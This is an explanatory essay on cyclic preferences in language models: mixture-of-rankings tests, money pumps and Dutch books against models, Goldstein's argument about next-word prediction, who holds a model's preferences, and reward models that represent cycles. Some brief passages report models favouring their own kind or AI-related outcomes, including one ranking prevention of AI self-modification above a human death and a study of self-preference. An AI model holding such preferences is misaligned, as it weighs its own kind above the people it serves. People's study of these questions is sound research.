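Even a consistent system will show some shortfall by chance, and the simulations show how much to expect. The models' shortfalls were larger than that in every task. They were still larger when Chawla and colleagues used only one version of the instructions and one order at a time, so changes in the instructions or the order can't fully explain the excess.

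Some of the violations are full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test has two limits. It uses average wins in place of the hidden scores, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together. It also assumes that errors are independent. If the model makes related errors about similar items, a single ranking might still explain some of the violations.

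### How many rankings?

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. In their mixture model, the system uses ranking k with probability w(k). It then tosses a coin with probability a(k), to allow for choices that it makes at random, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model with that ranking's scores. The overall probability is the sum over all the rankings:

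P(X over Y) = Σ w(k) × [a(k)/2 + (1 − a(k)) / (1 + e^(−(s_k(X) − s_k(Y))))]

They allowed up to five rankings and calculated an effective number from the weights. Two rankings that the system uses equally often count as 2, while a split of 90% and 10% counts as about 1.4. The results were:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
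| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The highest numbers are the least certain, because when Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

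Adding rankings never worsens the fit to the same data, so they also tested predictions for pairs they had left out of the fitting. In most cases the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

This is good evidence that several rankings often describe the choices better than one does, but weaker evidence that they explain the inconsistencies. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found only one ranking, although the choices in all eight were more inconsistent than one noisy ranking allows. OLMo 3's answers about half-lives, for example, had some of the largest violations in the study. Something other than multiple rankings must cause the inconsistencies in such cases, such as related errors or comparisons that weigh several features at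 once, as the flat-hunter's do.

Chawla and colleagues also compared the mixture only with single rankings, not with a description that permits real cycles. Finding out whether consistent rankings could produce all of a model's choices would require checking the mixture condition, as Song and colleagues did for Llama.

Gemma 4 31B scored 0.968 for transitivity on portfolios, but it violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a noisy ranking would in all four of Chawla's tasks. The results can differ this much because the portfolio score counts only cycles, and a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity without having cyclic preferences.

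The extra rankings also mean different things in different tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B puts Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, which together have a weight of 41%, but 41st in its main ranking. Denver is the 19th largest US city. About 14% of the triples that include Denver break strong stochastic transitivity, compared with about 6% of all triples. In this task, census figures show which comparisons are wrong and therefore which to revise. They also show that the main ranking is wrong about Denver, so keeping the model's most frequent choices would not correct the error.

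The moral dilemmas have no equivalent of a census to check answers against. When Chawla and colleagues applied their method to people's choices in the Moral Machine, the main ranking, with a weight of 59%, favored saving children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, favored saving doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the main one. A model that mixed the two could have cyclic preferences even if neither ranking contained a mistake, and the rankings' weights wouldn't by themselves show which ranking it should keep.

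### Measuring inconsistency in money

Economists also look for cycles in what an agent buys. Suppose there are two goods, and an agent with $10 to spend goes shopping on two days:

| | Price of each good | Basket bought | Cost of that basket | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1 and $2 | 2 and 4 units | $10 | $8 |
| Day 2 | $2 and $1 | 4 and 2 units | $10 | $8 |

The agent buys a different basket on each of the two days, and each time the other basket is cheaper. Its purchases therefore suggest that it prefers each basket to the other.

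The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules this out. When an agent buys one basket although it could afford another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much as the second. If a chain of such comparisons leads from basket X to basket Y, GARP requires that the agent never buy Y when X would have cost less. Andrews explains that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function could account for them all.

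The critical cost-efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. A comparison counts only if the rejected basket cost no more than a certain fraction of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest fraction at which the contradiction disappears. In the example, each rejected basket cost 80% of what the agent spent, so the index is 0.8. Fully consistent purchases have an index of 1.

The money-pump index measures how much a trader could make from an agent, as a share of what the agent spends. If the two sets of prices keep alternating, a trader can buy the second basket for $8 on a day like Day 1 and sell it to the agent for $10 on a day like Day 2. The trader can do the same with the first basket, buying on a day like Day 2 and selling on a day like Day 1. The trader makes $4 in total and the agent spends $20, so the index is 0.2.

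The indices can disagree. Suppose the second basket had cost exactly $10 on Day 1 and everything else in the last column stayed the same. The agent would still violate GARP, and the money-pump index would be 0.1. But the cost-efficiency index would be 1, because even a tiny reduction in the fraction removes the comparison on Day 1. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random makes such exact ties practically impossible. The money-pump index detects every violation, but it can jump when the agent's purchases change only slightly, which makes it awkward to use as a training penalty.

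Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The average cost-efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in similar experiments. Each task had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which left few opportunities for violations. The index also measures the size of violations rather than their number, so a system that often contradicted itself over very small amounts could still score 0.997. In a 2025 study by Wen, models satisfied GARP much less often when the prompt gave them a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert.

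### Exploiting language models

Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) exploited inconsistencies in language models, building money pumps from the models' intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities. They then repaired the models' outputs by post-processing, which changes the answers after the model has produced them. Reversing any one preference in a cycle would stop the pump, so a successful repair doesn't show that the method changed the right preference.

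In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related events constructed from stock-return data. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, especially when the events had richer logical connections.

These are inconsistencies in belief rather than cycles of preference, but one finding matters for both. Irrelevant details in the question could make the incoherence ten times as large. Most of the preference tests combine or correct for different presentations, so they may underestimate how much a language model could lose to an exploiter who looks for the wording and order of options that work best.

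## Agents without stable underlying attitudes

An agent can revise a preference only if it has one. Tests of language models record choices, and a model that picks A over B in one conversation and C over A in another may have no view about A that lasts across both. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way these models produce text guarantees cycles, and that this casts doubt on whether they could have beliefs and desires.

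### How next-word prediction can produce a cycle

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. The system then picks one. Greedy selection always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

Goldstein imagines asking a model to choose between two of three actions at a time. He supposes that its probabilities reflect four possible rankings:

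| Order, best first | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

(Goldstein's text at one point puts the total for A over B at 0.8, but the 0.6 he uses for the model's answer is right.)

Under greedy selection, the model always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and it will pay a little each time. The four orders correspond to the voters in Condorcet's paradox. Each order is consistent, but following the majority on every pair produces a cycle.

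A person who was unsure how to rank the actions could average over the orders instead. If each order gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three actions average one point, so this person would be indifferent. Goldstein draws a similar contrast for forecasts. Suppose someone thinks an event's true chance is 30% with probability 0.4, and 10% or 20% with probability 0.3 each. They will answer with the average, 21%, whereas a greedy model will answer 30%. He concludes that choosing the action with the highest expected value and choosing the likeliest next word are differently structured tasks.

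Under sampling, the model in the table gives all three cyclic answers in about 22% of rounds and completes the opposite cycle in another 6%. Goldstein thinks sampling makes things worse, because any two orders are then enough for a cycle. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C are a counterexample, since C always comes last and no combination of answers forms a cycle. But a trader could still profit without a cycle, because the model will sometimes pay to swap A for B and sometimes pay to swap B for A. The trader only has to repeat each offer until the model accepts.

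### Does the cycle have to occur?

Goldstein's argument makes three assumptions:

- **Semantic coherence.** The probability of an answer depends on what the question means, and fits the probabilities of answers to related questions.
- **Spread.** The model divides its probability among enough different orders.
- **Fresh questions.** Each question comes in a new conversation, so the model can't see its earlier answers.

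He says that, given semantic coherence, enough spread guarantees a cycle somewhere. The following comparison shows that it doesn't:

| Order | Goldstein's example | A model that follows scores |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 33% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 17% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 25% |
| B, C, A | 20% | 8% |
| C, A, B | 20% | 10% |
| C, B, A | 20% | 7% |
| Greedy choices | A over B, B over C, C over A | A over B, B over C, A over C |

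The right-hand model draws its first choice from A, B and C with odds of 3 to 2 to 1, then draws its second from the remaining two with the same odds. It spreads its probability more widely than Goldstein's model. But its pairwise answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, so its greedy choices cannot form a cycle, however many options there are.

Greedy choices form a cycle only when the probability is divided among the six orders in certain ways. If every division is equally likely, only one in sixteen produces a cycle. If any single order has more than half the probability, greedy selection follows that order on every pair, so no cycle forms. Next-word prediction can therefore produce cycles but does not have to, which fits the portfolio tests better, since some models had cycles there and others had none.

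### Post-training, temperature and written reasoning

Goldstein expects the spread to persist because models learn to match the variety of human text, and because developers penalise extreme predictions during training. But a next-word predictor can assign a very high probability to one answer where texts agree, for example about the capital of France. Developers also train models further to give answers people want, which can change the spread a great deal. Goldstein mentions this further training but sets it aside as irrelevant to his argument.

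Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a theory by Marks and colleagues of how this works. A model first learns to continue text as many different characters, and post-training then shifts most of the probability to one of them, a helpful assistant. If the assistant favours one ordering of the options strongly enough, the other characters no longer affect greedy choices. Ajayi and colleagues did find that most of the choice rates they recorded were near 0% or 100%. Goldstein also argues that making models larger can't remove the problem, but Andrews reports that Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found smaller departures from rational choice in later generations of models.

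Models may also lack semantic coherence. In the reversal curse, for example, a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may be unable to say who the first woman in space was. For preferences, semantic coherence amounts to the mixture condition, which holds when a set of consistent rankings could produce the model's choice probabilities. Song and colleagues found little evidence against this condition in Llama models, but a model that picks an option because of its position is not responding to the meaning of the question. Such failures can create a cycle or hide one, so they don't guarantee that a model's choices will be cyclic or that they won't be.

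A model can also seem to break the mixture condition even though its token probabilities satisfy it. Most systems have a setting called temperature, and lowering it makes the likelier answer even more likely. At a temperature of 1, Goldstein's model gives each cyclic answer 60% of the time, so the three figures sum to 1.8, which is below the mixture's limit of 2. At 0.5, each figure rises to about 69% and the sum to 2.08, which exceeds the limit. Greedy selection always picks the likeliest answer, so the sum rises to 3.

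The invented system's figures of 90%, 70% and 55%, which add up to 2.15, could have the same explanation. If it answered at a temperature of 0.5, its token probabilities would be about 75%, 60% and 53%, which add up to 1.88. The system could therefore be drawing on several consistent rankings after all.

A model that writes out the advantages of each option and scores them before answering is still predicting words, but the calculation makes one answer far more probable than the other. A next-word predictor can therefore choose by expected value, which Goldstein says it cannot coherently do. The answer may still be uncertain before the reasoning starts, because the model might give heavy weight to commute in one piece of reasoning and to size in the next. This may be why reasoning made most, but not all, of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested more consistent.

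### Consistency within one conversation

Goldstein considers three replies. The most promising drops the assumption that each question is asked in a new conversation. If the model answers all the questions in one conversation, its earlier answers are part of the text it continues, and nothing in principle prevents it from being consistent. He distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which exists only as long as the conversation does.

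Suppose the model in his example treats each answer as ruling out the orders that conflict with it, and uses greedy selection throughout. The first question then largely determines the result:

| First question | Answer | Orders still possible | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | A, B, C (2/3); C, A, B (1/3) | A, B, C |
| B or C? | B | A, B, C (2/3); B, C, A (1/3) | A, B, C |
| C or A? | C | B, C, A; C, A, B; C, B, A (1/3 each) | B or C first, never A |

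This context agent never has a cycle, so it has nothing to revise. But someone who wants it to choose A can open with the question about A and B, and someone who doesn't can open with the question about C and A. Under sampling, the order of the questions makes no difference, because the model in effect draws one ranking at the start and keeps it. The conversation ends with the ranking A, B, C 40% of the time and with each of the other three 20% of the time.

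Goldstein compares context agents to people who practise resolute choice. A context agent that has picked A over B and B over C then keeps A, even though it would have picked C over A in a fresh conversation. He leaves open whether its first choices give it consistent desires, or whether its desires are still cyclic and its earlier choices merely stop the desire for C over A from having any effect. In the second case, the agent avoids the loss even though its desires remain cyclic.

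This protection lasts for only one conversation. A trader who opens a new conversation for each of three offers faces three context agents, none of which has a record of what the others did. If the agents spend from the same account, the trader can still empty it, even if each agent is consistent.

### Preferences inside the network

Another reply is that a model may have coherent beliefs and desires that its answers fail to express. Goldstein compares this to a person trapped in a language model who can act only by setting its token probabilities. The person might have coherent preferences and still be unable to stop the model from accepting bad bets.

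Some researchers take a model's degree of belief in a claim to be the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the claim is true. Others train classifiers that use the network's internal activity to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Goldstein objects that neither state works like a belief, because human beliefs combine with desires to produce action, whereas these states produce an output without anything that acts as a desire. He adds that even if something did act as a desire, the resulting actions would lack the coherence that rational action requires.

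Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found something that plays a part similar to that of an underlying attitude. They gave two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and let them choose which to complete. They used the choices to calculate a score for each task, then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the score from the model's internal activity. On tasks the probe had not seen, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

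They then changed the activity directly, adding the pattern that the probe had identified to one task and subtracting it from the other. As they varied the strength and sign of the change, the chance that Gemma picked the first task went from about 1% to about 99%. A random pattern of the same size had no effect.

The probe also follows changes in what the model favours. It normally scores harmless tasks above harmful ones, by 4.52 points in Gemma. With a prompt to act as an evil character, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher than harmless ones. A comparison probe, built on a separate model that only encodes the content of text, still scored harmless tasks higher. So Gemma's probe seems to track how much the current character favours a task rather than what the task is about.

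This is probably the best recent evidence that models have something like preferences, and it weakens Goldstein's claim that nothing resembling desire affects their outputs. But changing the activity in the same way didn't control Qwen's choices. And when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadistic character, probes trained on either the ordinary assistant or the character were almost useless for predicting the other's preferences.

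The experiment also can't show whether the preferences are free of cycles. Gilg and colleagues gave each task a single score before they trained the probe, and single scores can't form a cycle. If a character picks whichever task has the higher internal value, and those values don't depend on the alternative, its preferences will be transitive. Choices from several characters could still form a cycle when combined.

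### Giving up consistent token probabilities

Goldstein's last reply is that a model could make its answers coherent by giving up semantic coherence. For instance, it could treat its choices between A and B and between B and C as basic, and derive its choice between A and C from them. If it picked A over B and B over C, it would then choose A over C with a probability of more than half, even if the texts it learned from favoured C.

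Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it treated the first two preferences as basic and derived the comparison between A and C from them, it would revise its preference for C over A. If it instead treated its preferences for B over C and C over A as basic, it would revise its preference for A over B. Deriving one comparison from the other two stops the cycle, but this rule doesn't determine which comparison the model should derive.

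Goldstein expects training to discourage this solution, because a model that overrides what people usually say predicts text less accurately. He also doubts that anyone could apply the method consistently to a whole language. A simpler variant makes the model certain of one answer to every question about preference, but he thinks training discourages that too. Both worries about training are weaker when developers train a model for more than predicting text, as they now do.

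### Cycles as evidence about beliefs and desires

Goldstein bases his conclusions about the mind on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. The strictest version requires the system's preferences to obey all the axioms of decision theory, so a single cycle could mean that it has no beliefs or desires. Goldstein finds this too strict, since people may have cyclic preferences too.

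He thinks people's lapses still fit the idea of an agent that pursues its goals imperfectly because of noise or particular biases. He argues that a model's lapses don't, because they are better explained by the model following its token probabilities, whatever text they produce.

That explanation is of limited use for predicting choices, because you have to run the model to find out the token probabilities. By contrast, Buchanan and Foster's simple formula for return and risk accounts for most of the open-weight models' preferences between portfolios. Similarly, even if someone's neurons fully explain what they do, we still learn a lot from knowing what they want. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss a form of interpretationism on which patterns in a system's overall behaviour are enough for it to have attitudes.

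Goldstein has also argued for the other side. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) holds that language models meet key conditions of the leading theories of mental representation. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman (2025) attribute beliefs and desires to a model as it runs in a particular conversation, partly because this predicts its behaviour well. These views are consistent with the argument from cycles, which is mainly against treating the model across all its conversations as one agent.

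### What each account of irrationality needs

A money pump needs only a system that makes choices and has something to lose. Traders can exploit a bank whose exchange rates are inconsistent, but we wouldn't call the list of rates irrational. Such a loss shows irrationality only if the agent knows what offers are coming, and a model that answers each offer in a fresh conversation has no information about later offers.

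Fink's account says that cyclic preferences can't all succeed, which assumes that the preferences have aims and that the agent holds them all at the same time. An agent whose preference aims at the better option would drop that preference on learning that the option isn't better. Telling a model something in a conversation doesn't change its weights, the numbers fixed by training, so the model as a whole doesn't drop any preference. A context agent might drop one for the rest of the conversation. But if a choice merely reflects the order in which the question named the options, no discovery about the options would lead the system to drop it, so the choice doesn't aim at the better option.

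Worsnip's account requires the agent to be disposed to give up at least one of the conflicting attitudes on becoming aware of them. A model that gave three answers in three separate conversations never becomes aware of all three. An experimenter could put them into one conversation and ask whether the model would change any. If it changes one, it may just be taking the question as a hint that something is wrong, so the experimenter should also ask the same question about consistent answers. A model that revises those just as readily isn't responding to the conflict.

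Even a model that passed this test might not satisfy Worsnip's account, because the disposition to correct cycles has to be part of what it is to have the preferences. Developers could train a system to correct any cycle it detects, and this alone wouldn't show that it had preferences.

Some philosophers doubt that standards of rationality apply to these systems. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, suggest that if language models think, they probably do so only by association, in a way that is neither rational nor irrational. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends a more sceptical argument, part of which is that models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions. If that is right, Fink's analysis of preferences as conditional intentions does not apply to them. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) borrows a more pragmatic approach from social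 scientists who study unfamiliar cultures. On this approach, whether to call strange behaviour irrational or explain it in non-rational terms depends on which is appropriate in the particular case.

### The trained model as the holder

If a system has preferences, the trained model is the obvious candidate for what has them. Beckmann and Butlin report three objections to this view by the philosopher David Chalmers: a model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation as a mind would, and it behaves very differently in different settings.

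Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by giving five models choices between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing an AI's shutdown. The question came either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and the models could reason before answering.

The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in different settings. This is good evidence that the model as a whole has some stable preferences. Within subjects, however, the order often changed. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI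 self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them in the news, Reddit and neutral settings.

Other studies also find that a model's preferences can change with the prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options under eight framings. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely changed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's preference for itself follows the identity a prompt gives it, even when that identity is false.

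Trhlik and colleagues fitted a consistent scale in each setting, so their results don't show how often cycles occur. But combining rankings from different settings can produce a cycle, for example if a model ranks A > B > C in a news article, B > C > A in an essay and C > A > B in a script. The model then needs a policy for combining its rankings or a reason to keep them separate. Reversing one preference in every setting would change rankings that were consistent within their own settings.

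### The context agent or character as the holder

Many philosophers instead look for the holder of the attitudes in the conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a quasi-agent that is attached to the memory of a conversation and has states that work like beliefs and desires. He leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting partner in a conversation with a chatbot is an illusion. Successive replies may come from computers in different cities, and only a transcript connects them. He compares this to seeing a new doctor at every visit who has read a transcript of the last appointment but is still not the same doctor.

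Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that the computers usually run identical copies of one model. A better comparison is a second doctor with the same memories and dispositions as the first. They argue that the character exists in the exchange between model and user, and that we should accept it as real because we need it to predict the conversation efficiently. If they are right, a user who money-pumps a character is also helping to create it, which makes it harder to say whose preferences the user is exploiting.

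Beckmann and Butlin object to Birch on different grounds. As a model processes a conversation, it stores internal information about each word and uses it to produce later ones. To test whether this information matters, they let a model drift into a character that claimed to be conscious, then edited only the stored information about its own replies. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the edit and a language model in all ten afterward, although the transcript was the same.

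If the context agent holds the preferences, the question of which one to revise arises within a single conversation, and choices from other conversations don't count against that agent. But a conversation may contain more than one holder. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that a change of character literally replaces one mind with another. An assistant that picks A over B and B over C, and an evil character that later picks C over A, would then resemble Rabinowicz's married couple, who lose money although neither has cyclic preferences. The remedy would be to prevent the change of character rather than to revise a preference.

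A similar problem arises when a company switches models during a conversation. The new model reads the transcript, so it can stay consistent with earlier choices, but it computes its own internal states anew. Chalmers counts this sequence as one continuing agent, while Beckmann and Butlin count it as two agents.

### A single latent ordering

Chawla and colleagues describe a model's choices as a mixture of several consistent latent rankings. We could treat one of these rankings as the model's real preferences and the others as interference. That ranking would have no cycle, so nothing in it would need revising, but we would need some reason to choose it over the others.

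Having the most weight is one possible reason, but choices between pairs can't always show which ordering has it. Compare Goldstein's mixture with another:

| Order | Goldstein's mixture | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.2 |

Both mixtures give a probability of 0.6 to each of A over B, B over C and C over A. An experimenter therefore can't tell whether the ranking A, B, C or the ranking B, C, A has the most weight, however often they repeat these questions in fresh conversations. Asking the model to rank all three options at once, or to answer all three questions in one conversation, could help.

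If no ordering has a special claim, the task is to aggregate the orderings, as in an election. The rules for repairing cycles are then no longer a way to find a mistaken preference, because none of the orderings need contain one. In Goldstein's example, they also don't determine which majority preference to give up, since all three majorities have the same margin.

The analogy with elections is also limited. The number of voters who hold each view matters because voters have a claim to be heard. It is hard to see why an ordering should count for more just because a model uses it more often, especially when changing the setting can change how often it does so. A set of preferences common to all of a model's characters might have a better claim to count, but Gilg and colleagues looked for one and found no clear sign of it.

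### The deployed system

The last candidate is the whole system that people use, including the model, its standing instructions, its stored notes and any accounts it controls. Unlike a context agent, it lasts from one conversation to the next, and unlike a latent ordering, it can hold resources and lose them. If its notes record that it chose A over B on Monday and B over C on Tuesday, it can detect on Wednesday that choosing C over A would complete a cycle.

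A memory of this kind lets the system revise its preferences but doesn't determine which one it should revise. If the system always keeps its oldest choices, or its latest ones, the result depends on the order in which people happened to ask the questions. It does better to store its reasons along with its choices, so that it can withdraw a choice it made for a poor reason. But a recorded reason may not be what produced the choice, so the system's operators should check whether the choice changes when that reason no longer applies.

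The evidence fits a view in which models have stable preferences on broad questions, characters have more detailed ones, and many close comparisons depend on the setting. The right response to a cycle can therefore be revision in one case and aggregation in another, even within the same system.

### When there is nobody to revise

If a system has no attitudes, its cycles aren't irrational on Fink's or Worsnip's account, but they can still do harm. The people who build the system or rely on it, rather than the system itself, then have a reason to repair the cycles, just as the bank has a reason to correct its exchange rates.

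This changes what counts as a good repair. Suppose a flat-finding service's recommendations follow the flat-hunter's cycle. The repair should depend on what the customer wants, not on which recommendation the service holds most firmly or would drop on reflection. If the customer cares most about a short commute, the service should reverse its recommendation of the lake flat over the garden flat, even if it makes that recommendation more regularly than the others.

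## Training models to remove or represent cycles

Developers can try to fix a system's cycles through training instead of correcting its answers afterwards. Both the feedback they train on and the trained model's choices may contain cycles.

### What a reward model does with a cycle

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which people or other language models judge two responses to the same prompt. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they cannot represent a cycle. If raters prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, the reward model will rank the three or tie them, and its scores will not show that they conflict with some of the raters' preferences.

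Which preference the reward model overrules can depend on how often the raters compared each pair. Suppose they favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. If they compare each pair 100 times, the model gives all three options the same score. If they compare C and A only 50 times, the best-fitting scores predict A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 60%. The model reverses the preference for C over A because that pair had the least data. If the raters had compared A and B half as often instead, the order would have been B, C, A. The developers may not have realised that their sampling plan would determine which preference was reversed.

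### Giving each response more than one number

A model can represent a cycle if it describes each response with several numbers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a General Preference Model that does this. In the simplest version, each option X has two numbers, a(X) and b(X), and the model calculates a preference score for each pair:

s(X over Y) = b(X) × a(Y) − a(X) × b(Y)

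It turns this score s into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Swapping X and Y changes only the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probabilities of X over Y and Y over X add to 1. If a is 1 for every option, the score is b(X) − b(Y), which gives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

We can also draw each option's two numbers as an arrow. If all the arrows have length 1, the preference score is the sine of the angle between them. Here is a cycle with C's arrow at 0°, B's at 120° and A's at 240°:

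| Preference | Angle from the second arrow to the first | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 120° | 0.87 | 70% |
| B over C | 120° | 0.87 | 70% |
| C over A | 120° (from 240° round to 360°) | 0.87 | 70% |

The probabilities add up to 2.11, more than any mixture of consistent rankings could produce. Multiplying the scores by 4 would raise each probability to 97%. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers per option, the model can reproduce any pattern of preference scores. The model also processes each response only once, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process every pair.

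They tested the model on four data sets that they had built from ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and that were designed to contain cycles. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models predicted between 50% and 63%. No ranking can match more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the Bradley–Terry models could not have done much better.

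On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% when both kinds of model used Gemma 2B, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. But each question in RewardBench pairs a better response with a worse one, so a model that can only rank responses could still get full marks. The extra numbers may have helped for reasons unrelated to cycles, so these results don't show that ordinary feedback contains many cycles.

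Language models trained on the new scores had mixed results. In one comparison, their responses beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 48.3% of the time, versus 44.2% when training used a Bradley–Terry reward model. But their responses were also longer, and after a correction for length their win rate was 37.7%, versus 42.2% with the Bradley–Terry model.

### Training without a best response

When the feedback is cyclic, there may be no best response to train towards. Several methods therefore look for a von Neumann winner, a random mixture of responses that does at least as well on average as any alternative when raters compare the two. If the invented system's figures of 90%, 70% and 55% came from raters, the von Neumann winner would give response C 8 times in 13, A 4 times and B once. Against a rival that always gives A, C wins 55% of the time, B wins 10%, and A ties with itself, which counts as 50%.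 Weighted by how often the mixture gives each response, these figures average exactly 50%.

Kemeny's rule ranks C last on the same figures, so a model trained to represent a cycle can behave very differently from one trained to remove it. The mixture doesn't require anyone to give up a preference, but the trained model will answer the same prompt differently on different occasions.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

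The General Preference Model cannot represent an option that beats everything in a cycle if it gives each option only two numbers. Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow, and an option beats only those whose arrows lie less than half a turn clockwise from its own. The arrows of a three-option cycle never fit inside a half-circle, so a fourth option cannot beat all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* and show that four numbers per option can be enough.

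They also argue that some cycles leave no room for D, however many numbers each option has. But their proof treats the cycle's arrows as fixed. In their example, different arrows would give exactly the same cycle and leave room for D.

Their own model adds a Bradley–Terry score r to a cyclic part c:

s(X over Y) = r(X) − r(Y) + c(X, Y)

D can now beat every option in the cycle if its r is high enough. This resembles HodgeRank's split into a rankable part and a cyclic part. For the split to be clean, each option's cyclic scores must average zero, which happens if the arrows sum to zero. In one trained model the average arrow was about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part probably included some of the ranking.

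Huang and colleagues tested the models on artificial data in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The models first learned that the fourth response wins and then learned the cycle, except for a General Preference Model with two numbers per response, which failed to learn the cycle. The combined model finished the first stage sooner than a General Preference Model with four numbers per response, and ended up more accurate.

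The gains on ordinary feedback were small. With Gemma 2B, the combined model scored 57.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 56.4% for the best alternative. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for a plain Bradley–Terry model. A gain of about one point is weak evidence that the split matters, because the score sometimes rose by as much as 0.6 points when Huang and colleagues removed single components from one version of their model.

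They also used the combined model to train language models in three rounds, with extra weight on the ranking at first. The cyclic part had no weight in the first round and only 42% of its full weight in the third. In a test with Gemma 2B as the preference model, reducing the weight on the cyclic part in this way gave a length-corrected win rate of 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than when both parts had full weight throughout.

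### Several criteria at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, distinguish two sources of cycles. A judge may be inconsistent on a single criterion, or may rank consistently on each criterion but produce a cycle by combining the rankings, as the flat-hunter does. They gave a language model a checklist for judging responses. The model produced fewer cycles when it judged each checklist item separately than when it gave one overall verdict, but some cycles remained.

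Their solution builds on the Blackwell winner, the policy (a rule for answering, possibly at random) that does best when an opponent picks both a rival policy and the criterion for comparing the two. For the three flats, the Blackwell winner recommends each flat a third of the time. If the opponent always recommends the garden flat and chooses commute as the criterion, the Blackwell winner ties when it also recommends the garden flat and loses otherwise. Its win rate is then one-sixth, counting a tie as half a win. An opponent can push the win rate of any other policy lower than that.

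With an opponent this strong, all policies can look bad. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore define a Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner, which faces an opponent that pays a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model before training. For each policy π, they find the criterion k and rival π′ that make this quantity smallest:

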